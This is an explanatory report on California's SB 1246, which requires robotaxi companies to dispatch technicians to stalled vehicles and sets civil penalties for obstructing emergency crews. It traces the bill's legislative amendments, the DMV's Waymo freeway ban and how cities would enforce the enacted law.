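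The DMV cited two recent incidents in the Bay Area, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). In one, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. In the other, a Waymo car on Highway 280 in San Francisco tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles during a traffic break, when officers slow or hold back the traffic behind them. The DMV said that Waymo's cars had kept driving into construction zones despite earlier corrective actions and restrictions.

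The ban applies to both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reported that it will last until Waymo corrects the problems.

The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", which matches the test for an immediate restriction. For deployment permits, that test appears in sections 228.22 and 228.24 of the regulations. Section 228.22 refers to the hazards of "testing", probably by mistake, so section 228.24 is the clearer authority for limiting a commercial service.

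Waymo said it was working with the DMV and other state officials to resume freeway driving, and stressed that the incidents near the Highway 101 construction site had caused no collisions or injuries. The lack of harm is relevant to how serious the incidents were, but the DMV's finding depends on what was likely to happen next, and a car that drives into a closed lane can easily hit a road worker.

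Waymo also paused its freeway service in the rest of the country. It had been using freeways in five areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Safety problems had now halted its freeway rides in California twice in 2026 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

Unlike in the Cruise case, the DMV did not need the company's agreement, and it could restrict Waymo on the type of road where the problems had occurred without affecting its service on city streets. But the DMV's main concern was construction zones. One of the two incidents involved police officers directing traffic, and neither involved a blocked fire engine or ambulance. It is still uncertain whether the DMV would restrict a company's permit mainly for delaying emergency crews.

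It is also unclear how many notices of noncompliance police have issued since July, or whether any of them contributed to the freeway bar.

### Do the notices need fines?

The Assembly committee's staff were still skeptical of the notices in June 2026, because the new regulations attached no penalty to them and the staff could not tell what the DMV would do after receiving one.

The case for the notices is that a record of violations can be effective even without fines. The DMV could infer from 40 similar illegal turns that the software has a fault, and it can now respond by limiting where the cars drive. Losing access to every freeway in California would probably cost Waymo far more than many traffic tickets.

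This argument is persuasive for traffic violations, as long as the DMV uses the record. A human driver can look up how many points will lead to a suspension, but the DMV has not set a number of notices that triggers a restriction, or even a review. The deployment rules do not require the DMV to publish the notices, so the public can't easily tell whether it is ignoring them. The freeway bar shows that the department will act on a repeated problem, at least when the problem could cause a death on a freeway.

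The argument is weaker for emergencies. A company can learn from a pattern of illegal turns and correct its software, but a fire crew blocked by a robotaxi needs the company to send help at once. The notice gives the company little reason to hurry, because it records a traffic violation but not how long the crew waited.

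## How Senate Bill 1246 changed in the legislature

SB 1246 began as a minor bill about crash data, with no provisions on emergency crews. The version Cortese introduced on 19 February 2026 would have required AVs to store sensor data from at least 45 seconds before a collision, up from 30, and, where feasible, from the 45 seconds after it. It would also have let the DMV hold its hearings on driverless cars online.

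On 24 March, Cortese replaced the text with a much longer bill about stalled cars and the people who deal with them. He chaired the Senate Transportation Committee, which held an informational hearing on AVs that day and approved his bill two weeks later. By the end of August, legislators had removed most of the bill's fixed numbers. They kept the $10,000 penalty for interfering with an emergency, but gave companies 30 minutes before it applies.

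| | 24 March | 18 May | Late June | August (final) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote staff | At least 1 for every 3 robotaxis | At least 1 for every 5 | No ratio | No ratio |
| Technician's arrival | Within 10 minutes | Within 20 minutes, 90% of the time | DMV guidelines | DMV guidelines |
| Licenses | California license for remote drivers, remote assistants and technicians | Same | US license for remote drivers and technicians | License valid in California, for remote drivers only |
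| Manual override | Emergency steering wheel in every driverless commercial vehicle | Same | Override in vehicles with driving controls; remote staff able to release, move or shut down the others | No general override requirement; same remote abilities for vehicles without controls |
| Penalty for blocking traffic | $1,000 after 5 minutes if the car is drivable; $5,000 after 30 minutes | Same | None | None |
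| Penalty for interfering with an emergency | $10,000, however short the delay | Same | $10,000, after 30 minutes from a request for a technician | Up to $10,000, after the same 30 minutes |

The late June column shows amendments that the Assembly Transportation Committee recommended on 22 June. When the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance heard the bill on 1 July, its staff described a text that included most of them.

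### The penalties

The March version would have penalized companies for almost any obstruction. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis lists $1,000 for each drivable car that obstructed the road for more than five minutes and $5,000 for any car that did so for more than 30. The deadlines for clearing the road started at detection and covered crosswalks, bicycle lanes, transit lanes and fire hydrants. A robotaxi stuck in a bus lane could have cost its company thousands of dollars even with no emergency nearby. The penalty for interfering with an emergency or a police operation was $10,000, even if the delay lasted only a minute.

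Other breaches would have cost $5,000 each. They included having too few remote staff, using staff without the right license, and violating the company's permit or any regulation that authorized its operations. After three violations, the DMV or the CPUC would have had grounds to suspend the company's permit or cut its fleet.

(The Assembly Transportation Committee's paper prints the penalty for a 30-minute obstruction as "$30,00". That could be a slip for $3,000, but the Senate analysis gives $5,000, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's list of the May amendments includes no change to it.)

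The Assembly Transportation Committee proposed striking the first two penalties. Its staff called it unrealistic, in any urban area, to fine a company $1,000 because a car had stalled for five minutes without a technician on the scene. But the five-minute limit applied only to cars that could still drive, which a company might move remotely. If a car needed a technician or a tow truck, the company had 30 minutes. The staff's objection was a fair criticism of the bill's separate deadlines for technicians, but it did not really address the $1,000 penalty.

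They were more sympathetic to emergency crews and kept the $10,000 penalty, but their amendment would apply it only if the interference lasted more than 30 minutes after an emergency response official requested a technician.

This made the penalty much narrower. During the December 2025 outage, for example, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance, and city staff first called the company at 5:28 p.m. to have the car moved. Under the March version, the city could have sought $10,000 for that delay without proving how long it lasted. Under the June version, it would have had to show that the call counted as a request for a technician and that the car was still in the way at 5:58 p.m. Staff called again at 5:55 p.m., three minutes before that cutoff, to ask when the field team would arrive.

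The amendment has a practical advantage, because a dispatch center can record when it asked for a technician, whereas only the company may know when its software first detected an obstruction. But if a crew is too busy to call, the time limit never starts, and the company owes nothing under this provision even if its robotaxi holds up a fire engine for 20 minutes.

Legislators weakened the penalties twice more. By 1 July, they had replaced the fixed amounts with maximums. That version of the bill still let a city seek $5,000 for any breach of the company's permit or the regulations behind it, but legislators had removed that power by the end of August.

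### Why a city has to sue

Cortese and SEIU California, the union that sponsored the bill, told the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff that they wanted cities to enforce the penalties much as they do for other traffic violations. Presumably a local officer would have issued a citation, and the company would have paid or contested it.

The staff did not think the March text would achieve this. The text let a city or county "impose" a civil penalty, but civil penalties are generally handled in court, and a judge would probably not have read the bill as letting a city collect one without a court's involvement. The staff suggested that Cortese spell out the procedure.

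In June, the Assembly Judiciary Committee asked for amendments that named the city attorney or county counsel and required an action in court. The draft still said that these lawyers "may impose" the penalty. The final text corrects this by having the lawyers bring the case and the court decide whether to impose a penalty. *SB 1246 advances, brings California one step closer*, an article by the union local SEIU 1021, is therefore a little misleading when it says the bill empowers local jurisdictions to impose fines.

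A lawsuit avoids the Judicial Council's main objection to the traffic tickets in early drafts of AB 1777, because civil courts routinely handle cases against companies. But a lawsuit can take months of work, and a city attorney might reasonably decide that a penalty of at most $10,000 for one blocked ambulance does not justify it.

The bill's opponents objected to any local enforcement, arguing that the state had given the regulation of AVs to the DMV and the CPUC, and that letting every city and county pursue penalties would create a patchwork. SEIU replied that the effects of new technology "are felt at the local level first". Conklin, for the League of California Cities, argued that taxpayers should not have to pay for moving stalled AVs.

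The objection that local lawsuits would create a patchwork of rules was strong against the earlier drafts, because hundreds of local governments could have sued over what a DMV permit condition meant and different judges could have given different answers. The objection is weaker against the final bill, because the duties are the same everywhere and a city can sue over only a few of them. Some cities will probably sue more readily than others, but that is true of most laws that local lawyers enforce.

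### Supporters and opponents

Labor organizations and first responders led the campaign for the bill. Besides SEIU, supporters included the Teamsters, the state labor federation, the California Professional Firefighters, the California Association of Highway Patrolmen and the California Police Chiefs Association. The firefighters told the Senate Judiciary Committee that San Francisco's fire department had reported more than 70 cases in 2023 of AVs interfering with fire or medical scenes. By August, the League of California Cities also backed the bill.

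The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association was the bill's main opponent. Aurora, Nuro, Zoox and several other AV developers also opposed it, as did the California Chamber of Commerce and the United Spinal Association, a disability organization. Tesla had joined them by June. Waymo does not appear by name on any of the committees' lists of opponents from April to July, although it had more driverless cars on California's roads than any other company. The Reason Foundation sent Cortese its objections in April.

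### Overlap with existing rules

Opponents mainly argued that California had just dealt with the problem. AB 1777's emergency duties were about to start, and the DMV adopted its new regulations while SB 1246 was still in the Senate. The industry association urged legislators to let those rules take effect before adding more. The Reason Foundation warned that the bill would contradict the DMV's work and disrupt a process that had already taken two years.

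After the DMV announced its regulations, Cortese's office released a statement, *Senator Dave Cortese Responds to California DMV Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*. In it, he called the regulations a sign of "growing recognition that stronger oversight is needed", but said they were not enough without enforceable accountability.

The Assembly Transportation Committee's staff found that the bill repeated the DMV's requirements for immobilization reports and interaction plans. But neither AB 1777 nor the DMV's regulations required a company to send someone to a stalled car, which is what crews had been waiting for on the night of the outage.

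Legislators cut some of the bill's overlap with DMV reporting. Early versions, for instance, required monthly counts of how often people had to take control of the cars. The final bill instead requires quarterly records centered on response times, which the DMV did not already collect in that form. Its requirements start in July 2028, so AB 1777 will apply by itself for two years, which is close to what the industry wanted.

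### Arrival times

The opponents objected to the ten-minute deadline for technicians. They told the Senate Judiciary Committee that technicians might not be able to reach a vehicle on a highway within an hour, and that the average commute in Los Angeles took nearly 32 minutes.

They also claimed that some California highways have more than 60 miles between exits, citing exits 50 and 78 on Interstate 40. That figure looks wrong, because California numbers its exits by mile, so those two should be about 28 miles apart. Still, nobody can reliably drive 28 miles in ten minutes, so the objection holds for remote highways.

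The commute comparison is less convincing, because a company can station technicians around a city so that none of them has to cross it. The figures that the companies gave the CPUC in 2023 are better evidence. Waymo took about 10 minutes on average to retrieve a car in San Francisco, and Cruise took 14. At that pace, both would often have missed a ten-minute limit, even in a compact city. The May version's limit of 20 minutes in 90% of cases might have been achievable in San Francisco.

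In June, the bill briefly required the DMV to set maximum response times by regulation. The Assembly Transportation Committee's staff objected to any fixed maximum, citing the 194,547 crashes that police reported in California in 2023 and the 87 hours that the average Los Angeles driver lost to congestion in a year. The committee instead asked for guidelines on "reasonable" times, which can vary with location and traffic. Guidelines are weaker than a fixed maximum because missing one carries no penalty of its own.

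The rules on who could employ technicians also changed. The March version would have had the California Highway Patrol register the contractors. Cortese dropped this in May and required a contractor to employ at least 50 technicians. Staff of the Communications and Conveyance Committee called that number "seemingly arbitrary" and noted that a small tow company nearby might reach a car sooner. The final version also lets a contractor use tow operators that already work with public agencies.

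### The staffing ratio

The Senate Transportation Committee's staff estimated that Waymo had about one remote assistant on duty for every 40 cars. The real number of cars per assistant was probably lower, because the whole fleet is never on the road at once. If all of Waymo's roughly 3,000 cars had been running in California, the March ratio would have required 1,000 remote staff and the May ratio 600, compared with the roughly 70 on duty.

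The Senate staff found no agreement among researchers on the right number. Studies had suggested anything from two cars per person to 12.

The Assembly Transportation Committee's staff relied on one of these studies, Bogg and Birrell's *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, in which people monitored simulated AVs. According to the staff's summary, it was best for each person to supervise five to seven cars. Supervisors understood what was happening and made decisions best with five, and could cope with nine during a short surge. With only three, they tended to micromanage, mistaking normal driving for a problem and handing over control of the car unnecessarily.

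The study found that supervisors had too little to do with three cars per person, the number in the March version. The change to five fits that finding much better.

The study probably could not justify any ratio for Waymo, though. Its participants watched the cars continuously, while Waymo says its assistants respond only when a car sends a request for help. One person can answer requests from far more cars than they can watch, as long as the requests don't all come at once. The Reason Foundation similarly complained that the ratio had no connection to how often cars requested help per hour, trip or mile.

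The Assembly staff overstated the findings in the other direction when they wrote that the research suggested higher ratios were "still safe". The study supports nine cars for a short time and provides very little evidence about 40.

The industry association wanted to see first whether companies could meet AB 1777's 30-second response limit, and the Assembly Transportation Committee agreed. The final bill drops the staffing ratio and instead requires enough staff to respond immediately. This is probably the better rule, because a fixed ratio could have required more staff than needed on a quiet night and might not have provided enough in a blackout.

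The same committee also added a duty aimed at blackouts. If a failure affects a company's whole fleet, the company must immediately tell the affected cities and their dispatchers where its cars are and what condition they are in. An early definition of such a failure covered any event that might affect "multiple" vehicles, and staff of the Communications and Conveyance Committee worried that dispatchers would get too many notices about minor problems. In August the threshold became a "substantial number" of vehicles within one local jurisdiction.

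### Jobs in the Philippines

The March version required remote assistants, remote drivers and technicians to be in the United States and hold a California driver's license. Few, if any, of Waymo's remote assistants would have qualified, because about half worked in two cities in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan.

Cortese and SEIU argued that remote staff should know California's traffic laws, and that long distances could delay communication with the cars. SEIU also argued that the new jobs should be in the United States because AVs were replacing human drivers there.

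The Assembly Transportation Committee's staff saw a legal problem with requiring assistants to have a California license, because only California residents can get one and the US Supreme Court has generally been skeptical of state laws that tie jobs to residency. The staff also thought that assistants did not need an American license because they do not drive the cars.

The safety argument is much stronger for remote drivers than for assistants, who do not steer or brake. SEIU's point about jobs may be a good reason to keep the work in the country, but it does not depend on how well assistants in Manila do the work.

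In the end, the limits applied only to remote drivers, and Waymo says it has none, so it can keep its assistants in the Philippines. This was probably SEIU's biggest loss. In the bill's opening findings, the Legislature still declares that people who provide "remote input" must be in the United States, but the operative sections don't require this of assistants.

### The steering wheel and federal law

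The March version of the bill would have required every driverless commercial vehicle to have an emergency steering wheel, so that first responders could drive it out of the way. Zoox builds its vehicles without one. The Highway Patrol would have had to approve each company's override system. It expected the bill to cost it about $17 million a year for 61 new positions, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. The money would have come largely from a state fund that was expected to run out as soon as 2028–29, according to the governor's budget.

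Cost was probably one reason the Highway Patrol lost its role. The other was federal preemption, the principle that federal law overrides state law when the two conflict. Congress can write preemption into a statute, or it can regulate a subject so fully that states cannot add their own rules. A state law is also preempted if a company cannot obey both it and federal law.

Under the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Act, states generally cannot set vehicle safety standards that are inconsistent with federal ones. Requiring a steering wheel regulates vehicle design, and the Assembly Transportation Committee's staff thought it unusual for the Highway Patrol to set design rules for an override. Requiring a company to send a technician to a stalled car regulates what the company does after the car has stopped. Legislators made the bill easier to defend by removing the steering wheel requirement. The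 bill could still be challenged over the abilities that remote staff must have when a vehicle has no controls, since a company may need to build those abilities into the vehicle.

The SELF DRIVE Act (H.R. 7390), introduced in the US House of Representatives in February 2026, poses a larger threat. It would set national AV rules and allow Level 4 and 5 vehicles without manual controls. The version that California's Senate committees reviewed in April would have expressly preempted all state and local AV laws. If Congress passed that version, AB 1777 and SB 1246 could both become unenforceable.

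The federal bill was still a proposal in April. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff called its passage speculative and concluded that preemption was not yet an issue. The Transportation Committee's staff were more cautious because other federal proposals had contained similar clauses and more would probably follow. At a US Senate hearing in February, members of both parties agreed that Congress should regulate self-driving cars but had concerns about safety and privacy (Medill on the Hill, 2026).

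The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's July 2026 warning about interference with emergency vehicles is not a federal safety standard, so it should not stop California from setting its own duties. Later that month, San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie backed a proposal in Congress on how autonomous vehicles deal with first responders, according to *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026).

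### The votes

SB 1246 passed its three Senate committees by 8 to 3, 9 to 3 and 5 to 2. Scott Wiener, who represented San Francisco, was the only Democrat to vote against it in the Judiciary Committee. The full Senate passed it 27 to 9 on 27 May. The bill still had the 1:5 staffing ratio, the 20-minute target and the emergency steering wheel.

The Assembly passed the much narrower version 65 to 11 on 30 August, according to GovBuddy. Because the Assembly had changed the bill, the Senate had to vote again, and it accepted the amendments 28 to 7 the next day. That was one more vote in favor and two fewer against than in the Senate's earlier vote, before three months of concessions.

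## Senate Bill 1246 as enacted: how a fine is imposed

From 1 July 2028, a city or county in California can sue a robotaxi company for not sending a technician when it should, or for not warning the city about a breakdown across its fleet. A court can order the company to pay up to $5,000 per violation. If one of its cars obstructs an emergency for more than 30 minutes after an official asks for a technician, the limit is $10,000 per car.

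These penalties and most of the duties they enforce are in sections 38800 to 38807 of the Vehicle Code. GovBuddy, a site that tracks legislation, publishes the full text of the act, but the summary at the top of that page is wrong. It describes an early draft that required one remote worker for every three robotaxis, although the site marks the summary as verified on 2 October 2026.

### When a company must send a technician

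A company must dispatch a local incident technician immediately when it learns that a crash or other incident has immobilized one of its cars, blocked traffic or emergency access, created a hazard or left the car in need of help on the scene. Under section 38801, electronic notice is enough, so the duty can begin when software reports that the car is stuck, even if no official has called.

The company must also dispatch a technician immediately when an emergency response official or a 911 dispatch center asks for one. For the new chapter, the Legislature added traffic control, traffic enforcement and parking enforcement staff to the list of emergency response officials, so a parking officer who finds a robotaxi blocking an ambulance can request a technician without waiting for the police.

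Another subdivision appears to limit these requests by letting an official ask for a technician after determining that remote staff cannot reasonably deal with the problem. A company might argue that a firefighter who asked for a technician without first contacting remote staff made no valid request. This argument looks weak, because the official makes the determination and the main rule has no such condition. A dispatcher could prevent this dispute by noting in the log that remote help had failed.

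The dispatch duty may also apply more broadly than legislators intended. The $10,000 penalty covers only vehicles operating commercially, but the general duty to send a technician covers any "autonomous vehicle", which includes a Level 3 car with its owner at the wheel. Under a literal reading, a carmaker that learns electronically that a customer's Level 3 sedan has crashed would have to send a technician. Section 38751 avoids this problem because it applies only to vehicles with no human operator inside.

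### When many cars fail at once

When a fleetwide failure could create a traffic hazard or slow emergency crews, the company must warn the affected cities and, "where appropriate", send technicians to cars that remote staff can't recover.

The failure must arise from shared software, communications, navigation or another shared operational system, and it must affect a "substantial number" of cars. The Legislature did not specify how many that is. The December 2025 outage would probably qualify, since many of Waymo's cars were waiting for the same overloaded team of remote assistants. Waymo could reply that the trouble arose from the power grid, which is not a system its cars share. The Legislature could have settled the matter by mentioning power cuts in the definition.

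The words "where appropriate" also give a company more discretion than it has with a single stuck car, for which it must dispatch a technician immediately. This is realistic, because no company keeps 40 technicians on standby in case many cars get stuck at once. But a city and a company could easily disagree about which of the two duties applies to each car.

### How soon the technician should arrive

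A technician who leaves immediately may still take an hour to arrive. Section 38802 therefore tells the DMV to adopt guidelines on reasonable response times. The department must consider:

- whether the area is urban, suburban, rural or remote;
- how serious the incident is, and whether it involves an emergency response or an evacuation;
- road and traffic conditions;
- the size and concentration of the company's local fleet, including whether it has enough technicians for several incidents at once;
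- other operational and safety factors, such as what first responders need.

The DMV could, for example, expect a technician within 15 minutes in downtown San Francisco and within an hour on a desert highway.

If a robotaxi blocks a bus lane with no emergency nearby, and a technician sets out immediately but arrives two hours later, the company may well have failed to meet the guidelines. But it has probably complied with section 38801, so a city would have nothing to sue over. A judge could still use the guidelines to decide the size of the penalty in a case that does qualify.

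The guidelines might also conflict with the statewide 30-minute limit. If the DMV decided that 45 minutes was reasonable in a rural county, a technician could arrive within the guideline and still be too late to prevent a $10,000 claim. A judge would probably reduce or refuse the penalty, but the Legislature did not require judges to do so.

### Vehicles without a steering wheel

Section 38803 covers commercial vehicles without manual controls, such as the ones Zoox builds. Remote staff must be able to turn the vehicle off and keep it still, make it move as an official directs, or put it in neutral so that the official can move it.

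The Legislature joined these abilities with the same ambiguous "or" it used in AB 1777. If these methods do not work, the company must immediately send a technician or a tow operator, as the official requests.

A city cannot seek a fine for a breach of section 38803 alone, but the DMV must not allow the deployment of any vehicle that does not comply with the section. For a company with a purpose-built fleet, this ban is a far greater threat than a $10,000 penalty. The ban does not mention testing permits.

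### Training and records

Section 38804 gives new duties to the Commission on Peace Officer Standards and Training (POST), which sets training standards for California police. POST must write standards for the training that manufacturers provide on manual override systems, and review and certify their materials. It can charge the manufacturers for this work.

A new section of the Penal Code also requires POST to create a voluntary course for police. Officers would learn to use an override, deal with a commercial AV in an emergency and issue a notice of noncompliance. The course is not for firefighters, but POST must consult the State Fire Marshal's office when designing it.

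Section 38804 also refers to written guidance that manufacturers are "required" to provide, but nothing in the act requires it. The phrase is probably left over from the March draft, which, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, did require the guidance.

Under section 38805, each company must keep records of how quickly technicians respond and how it handles immobilizations, obstructions, crashes, emergencies, fleetwide failures and officials' requests. It sends these records to the DMV every quarter. The department must publish summary statistics for each manufacturer and may share the records with the CPUC.

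Cities know very little about this work. In April 2026, staff of the Senate Transportation Committee found that Waymo had begun using local technicians, but they found little information about how many there were, how long they took to arrive or whether Waymo employed them directly. The new statistics should help show response times, but an average of 12 minutes could include a case in which an ambulance waited 50, and a city might have to sue to see the underlying record.

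### Changes outside the new chapter

The 2028 version of section 38751 keeps AB 1777's telephone line, voice device and geofencing rules, and adds three duties. A company must arrange enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions it plans for. It must have enough remote staff to respond immediately to every call or incident for which someone requests their help. It must also acknowledge a geofencing message within two minutes, so that the dispatcher knows the message arrived.

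The capacity rule relies on the company's own estimate of how many cars will need help at once, so a company that guesses too low could comply and still run out of capacity. The staffing rule is stricter because it excuses a company only for wider telecommunications failures, not for a sudden rise in requests. Waymo's backlog in the December outage would therefore have broken the staffing rule, at least for cars that were still online.

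Under section 38754, a remote driver's license must be valid in California and have the right class and endorsements for the vehicle. SFCTA told residents that remote drivers need a US license, but the Legislature did not specify which country must issue the license.

### From a blocked fire station to a court order

Suppose a robotaxi stops across the entrance to a fire station at 3:00 p.m., just as the crew receives a call. For the city to collect the larger penalty, the following has to happen:

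1. **Obstruction.** The car must be operating as a commercial vehicle, and it must obstruct or interfere with an emergency or a police operation. Here it is keeping an engine inside the station.
2. **Request.** A firefighter talks to a remote assistant through the car's voice device, but the assistant cannot move the car. At 3:10 p.m. the firefighter asks for a technician.
3. **Thirty minutes.** The car must still be interfering with the emergency after 3:40 p.m. The ten minutes before the request do not count.
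4. **Lawsuit.** The city attorney files a civil case. In an unincorporated area, which is outside any city's limits, the county counsel would do it. The city needs evidence of when the firefighter asked and how long the interference lasted.
5. **Decision.** The judge must consider how serious the violation was, how long it lasted, what it led to, whether it affected emergency crews, traffic or public safety, and whether the company had done it before. The judge must also consider any other relevant circumstances, and can then order any amount up to $10,000, or nothing.
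6. **Payment.** The money goes to the city or county that brought the case. The Legislature did not reserve any of it for the fire department.

The judge may also consider circumstances beyond the company's reasonable control if they materially contributed to the violation. In a blackout, for example, Waymo could point out that it did not cause the power cut, and the city could answer that Waymo decided how many people would be available to help its cars. Both points would be fair, and a judge could reduce the penalty without waiving it.

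Press accounts have simplified this process. Moon wrote that companies would pay if their vehicles blocked first responders for more than 30 minutes, but left out the request for a technician. SFCTA included the request, but wrote that cities and counties could "also" take legal action, which suggests that a lawsuit is a separate option. Under SB 1246, a lawsuit is the only way to get either penalty.

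### Three examples

A technician tows the robotaxi away from the fire station at 3:38 p.m., 28 minutes after the firefighter's request. The company owes nothing under the 30-minute rule, even though its car blocked the station for 38 minutes. It could still owe up to $5,000 if it did not dispatch the technician immediately. That duty began at 3:00 p.m. if the company's software reported then that the car was stuck, so a company that waited for the request at 3:10 could have dispatched the technician ten minutes late.

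If the technician tows the car away at 3:50 p.m., after 40 minutes, the city can ask for up to $10,000. One violation of the dispatch duty would raise the maximum to $15,000. The $10,000 limit would be the same if the car had stayed for three hours, but the judge would have to consider the longer delay when setting the amount.

Suppose a software fault strands 40 robotaxis in one city, and 12 of them obstruct emergency crews for more than 30 minutes after officials request technicians. The maximum fine for those 12 is $120,000. The other 28 add nothing to the fine under the 30-minute rule, even if they block traffic all evening.

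The company might also owe penalties under section 38801. If it sent no technicians to the 40 cars, and a court treated each car as a separate violation, the maximum would rise by $200,000. Failing to warn the city about the breakdown could add $5,000. These penalties are much less certain, because the Legislature did not explain how to count violations and required technicians only "where appropriate" in a fleetwide failure.

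Under the March draft, the same incident would probably have cost the company more. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis does not explain whether a city could collect both the $10,000 penalty for interference and the $5,000 penalty for a long obstruction for the same car. If it could collect only the higher penalty, and the other 28 cars all blocked the road for more than 30 minutes, the company would have owed $120,000 for the 12 cars and $140,000 for the 28, a total of $260,000. If the city could have collected both penalties for the 12 cars, the total would have been $320,000.

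Those totals might be too low, because the March draft had no grace period for emergencies. Any of the 28 cars that had held up an ambulance for five minutes would have moved from the $5,000 group to the $10,000 group.

Neither version would cost a subsidiary of Google's parent company much, but the final penalty is still most likely to be useful in a fleetwide case. The act does not let a winning city recover its lawyers' fees, but a city attorney could make a lawsuit more worthwhile by combining claims over 12 cars from one night, or over several incidents from one year.

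### Duties without a fine

Cities can enforce only a small part of the act in court. The table shows companies' main duties from July 2028 and the largest penalty a city or county can seek under SB 1246.

| Duty | Section | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Answer officials within 30 seconds | 38751 | None |
| Pass on and acknowledge a geofencing message within two minutes | 38751 | None |
| Have enough remote staff and communications capacity | 38751 | None |
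| Use remote drivers in the United States with a valid license | 38754 | None |
| Dispatch technicians and give notice of fleetwide failures | 38801 | $5,000 per violation |
| Meet the DMV's response-time guidelines | 38802 | None |
| Let remote staff release, move or turn off vehicles without manual controls | 38803 | None, but the DMV cannot permit deployment |
| Keep records and send them to the DMV | 38805 | None |
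| Stop obstructing an emergency within 30 minutes of a request for a technician | 38806 | $10,000 per vehicle |

The DMV can still act against a company's permit for some of these breaches. But the omission of the 30-second rule is a serious weakness because it also affects the 30-minute limit. A dispatcher on hold has not yet asked for a technician, so a company that takes 20 minutes to answer can argue that the 30 minutes began only when somebody picked up. That would give it 20 more minutes to move the car.

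If officials were again kept on hold for a long time, as in the December outage, a judge could treat the start of a call as the request, or treat the wait as a reason for a higher penalty. The Legislature could have avoided the question by starting the 30 minutes when an official first tries to contact the company.

Firefighters can also report a car in their way by scanning a QR code on it, according to ABC7 San Francisco, though a Fire Department spokesperson told the station that this works only some of the time. A successful scan would probably notify the company electronically, which would oblige it to send a technician. It is less clear whether a scan counts as a request for a technician, so it is safer for the crew to ask for one by voice as well.

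### What counts as 30 minutes of interference

The 30-minute rule covers interference with an emergency, and that interference may end long before the car moves. Suppose a robotaxi blocks a narrow street and a fire engine takes five minutes to find another way around. The car may sit there for another hour, but the company can argue that the interference lasted only five minutes. The rule fits a car stuck at a fire scene or in front of a station much better than one that delays a passing ambulance.

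A company can also avoid a penalty under the 30-minute rule if first responders move the car themselves. In a case like the grass fire near Redwood City, if an officer asked for a technician at the start and got the car out of the way within half an hour, the company would owe nothing under that rule, even if its technician never arrived. It could still owe up to $5,000 if it never sent one.

Ordinary retrievals are unlikely to reach the limit if companies are still as quick as Waymo and Cruise said they were in 2023. In that case, the $10,000 penalty will apply mainly when a company's system for helping crews fails. The penalty gives companies a reason to prepare for a blackout or a software fault, but it will do little to prevent the short delays that worried San Francisco's fire chief in 2023.

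### Which companies and cars the penalty covers

The larger penalty applies only to AVs operating as commercial vehicles. Section 260 of the Vehicle Code defines these as vehicles that carry people for hire, compensation or profit, or that mainly carry property. A company that gives free rides might argue that its cars don't qualify. Zoox was running a free public trial in San Francisco in April 2026, according to the Senate Transportation Committee. A city could reply that a company offers free rides to build a profitable business, but it would be better to settle the question before a car blocks an ambulance.

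The Legislature also did not specify who pays the $10,000. Section 38801 places its duties on the manufacturer, so a city would presumably sue the manufacturer. But some robotaxi services involve several businesses. The committee described plans for a San Francisco service in which Nuro would supply the self-driving software, Lucid the cars and Uber the app. Nuro holds the DMV permits and would be the most likely defendant, although the three companies could agree to share the cost.

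### San Francisco's own proposal

Under section 38806(e), the penalty section does not prevent a local jurisdiction from using its "other enforcement authorities". A city can still issue parking tickets, for example. But the provision preserves only the powers a city already has, and does not let it license robotaxis or set its own limit on how long they can block a street.

While the bill was in the Assembly, San Francisco was already considering another way to charge companies. In July 2026, Supervisor Connie Chan proposed a "cost recovery fee" that would cover false emergency reports caused by AVs as well as delays to emergency crews. Her office told ABC7 that the city attorney was drafting the legislation, and hoped it would take effect by the end of the year. KQED reported that another supervisor, Bilal Mahmood, had submitted a letter of inquiry about the gridlock on 4 July.

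On 28 July, Chan was still working on a draft, according to The Voice's *San Francisco officials back robotaxi federal bill following Waymo incidents* (2026). Chan also wanted a full account of how the vehicles had affected emergencies in the city. It is unclear whether the Board of Supervisors has considered the proposal since then.

The fee could cover costs that SB 1246 leaves out. If a robotaxi company calls 911 for a passenger who turns out to be asleep, the city could charge the company for the wasted trip. It could also charge for a ten-minute delay, or for a delay during which nobody asked for a technician.

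A company might sue over a San Francisco fee on the ground that the state, not the city, regulates AVs. Section 38806(e) would not necessarily protect the fee, because it only keeps the penalty section itself from barring the fee. The city would have a stronger case if it charged no more than the incident had cost it. If it charged $10,000 for ten minutes of a crew's time, a court could reasonably see the fee as a fine.

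### What has to happen before July 2028

The DMV has 21 months from the signing to adopt its response-time guidelines, which leaves little extra time, since it took about 19 months to adopt regulations under AB 1777. The Senate Appropriations Committee expected the department to spend about $115,000 writing regulations for the March version of the bill, which had a fixed ten-minute limit for technicians. The final act probably gives the DMV a harder task, because it has to decide what response times are reasonable in places as different as downtown Los Angeles and the Mojave Desert.

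The Legislature also made a mistake with the dates. The DMV must adopt the guidelines "on or before" 1 July 2028, but the chapter containing that instruction does not become operative until the same day. Read literally, the law does not require the department to start work before then. It will presumably start earlier, but companies could still receive the guidelines too late to hire and station technicians before the penalties begin.

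POST's duty to create the police course begins on 1 July 2028 and has no completion date, so officers may start requesting technicians under the new law before the course exists. It is unclear how much progress either agency has made since the signing. In San Francisco, SFCTA staff planned to update their board on the law on 10 November 2026.
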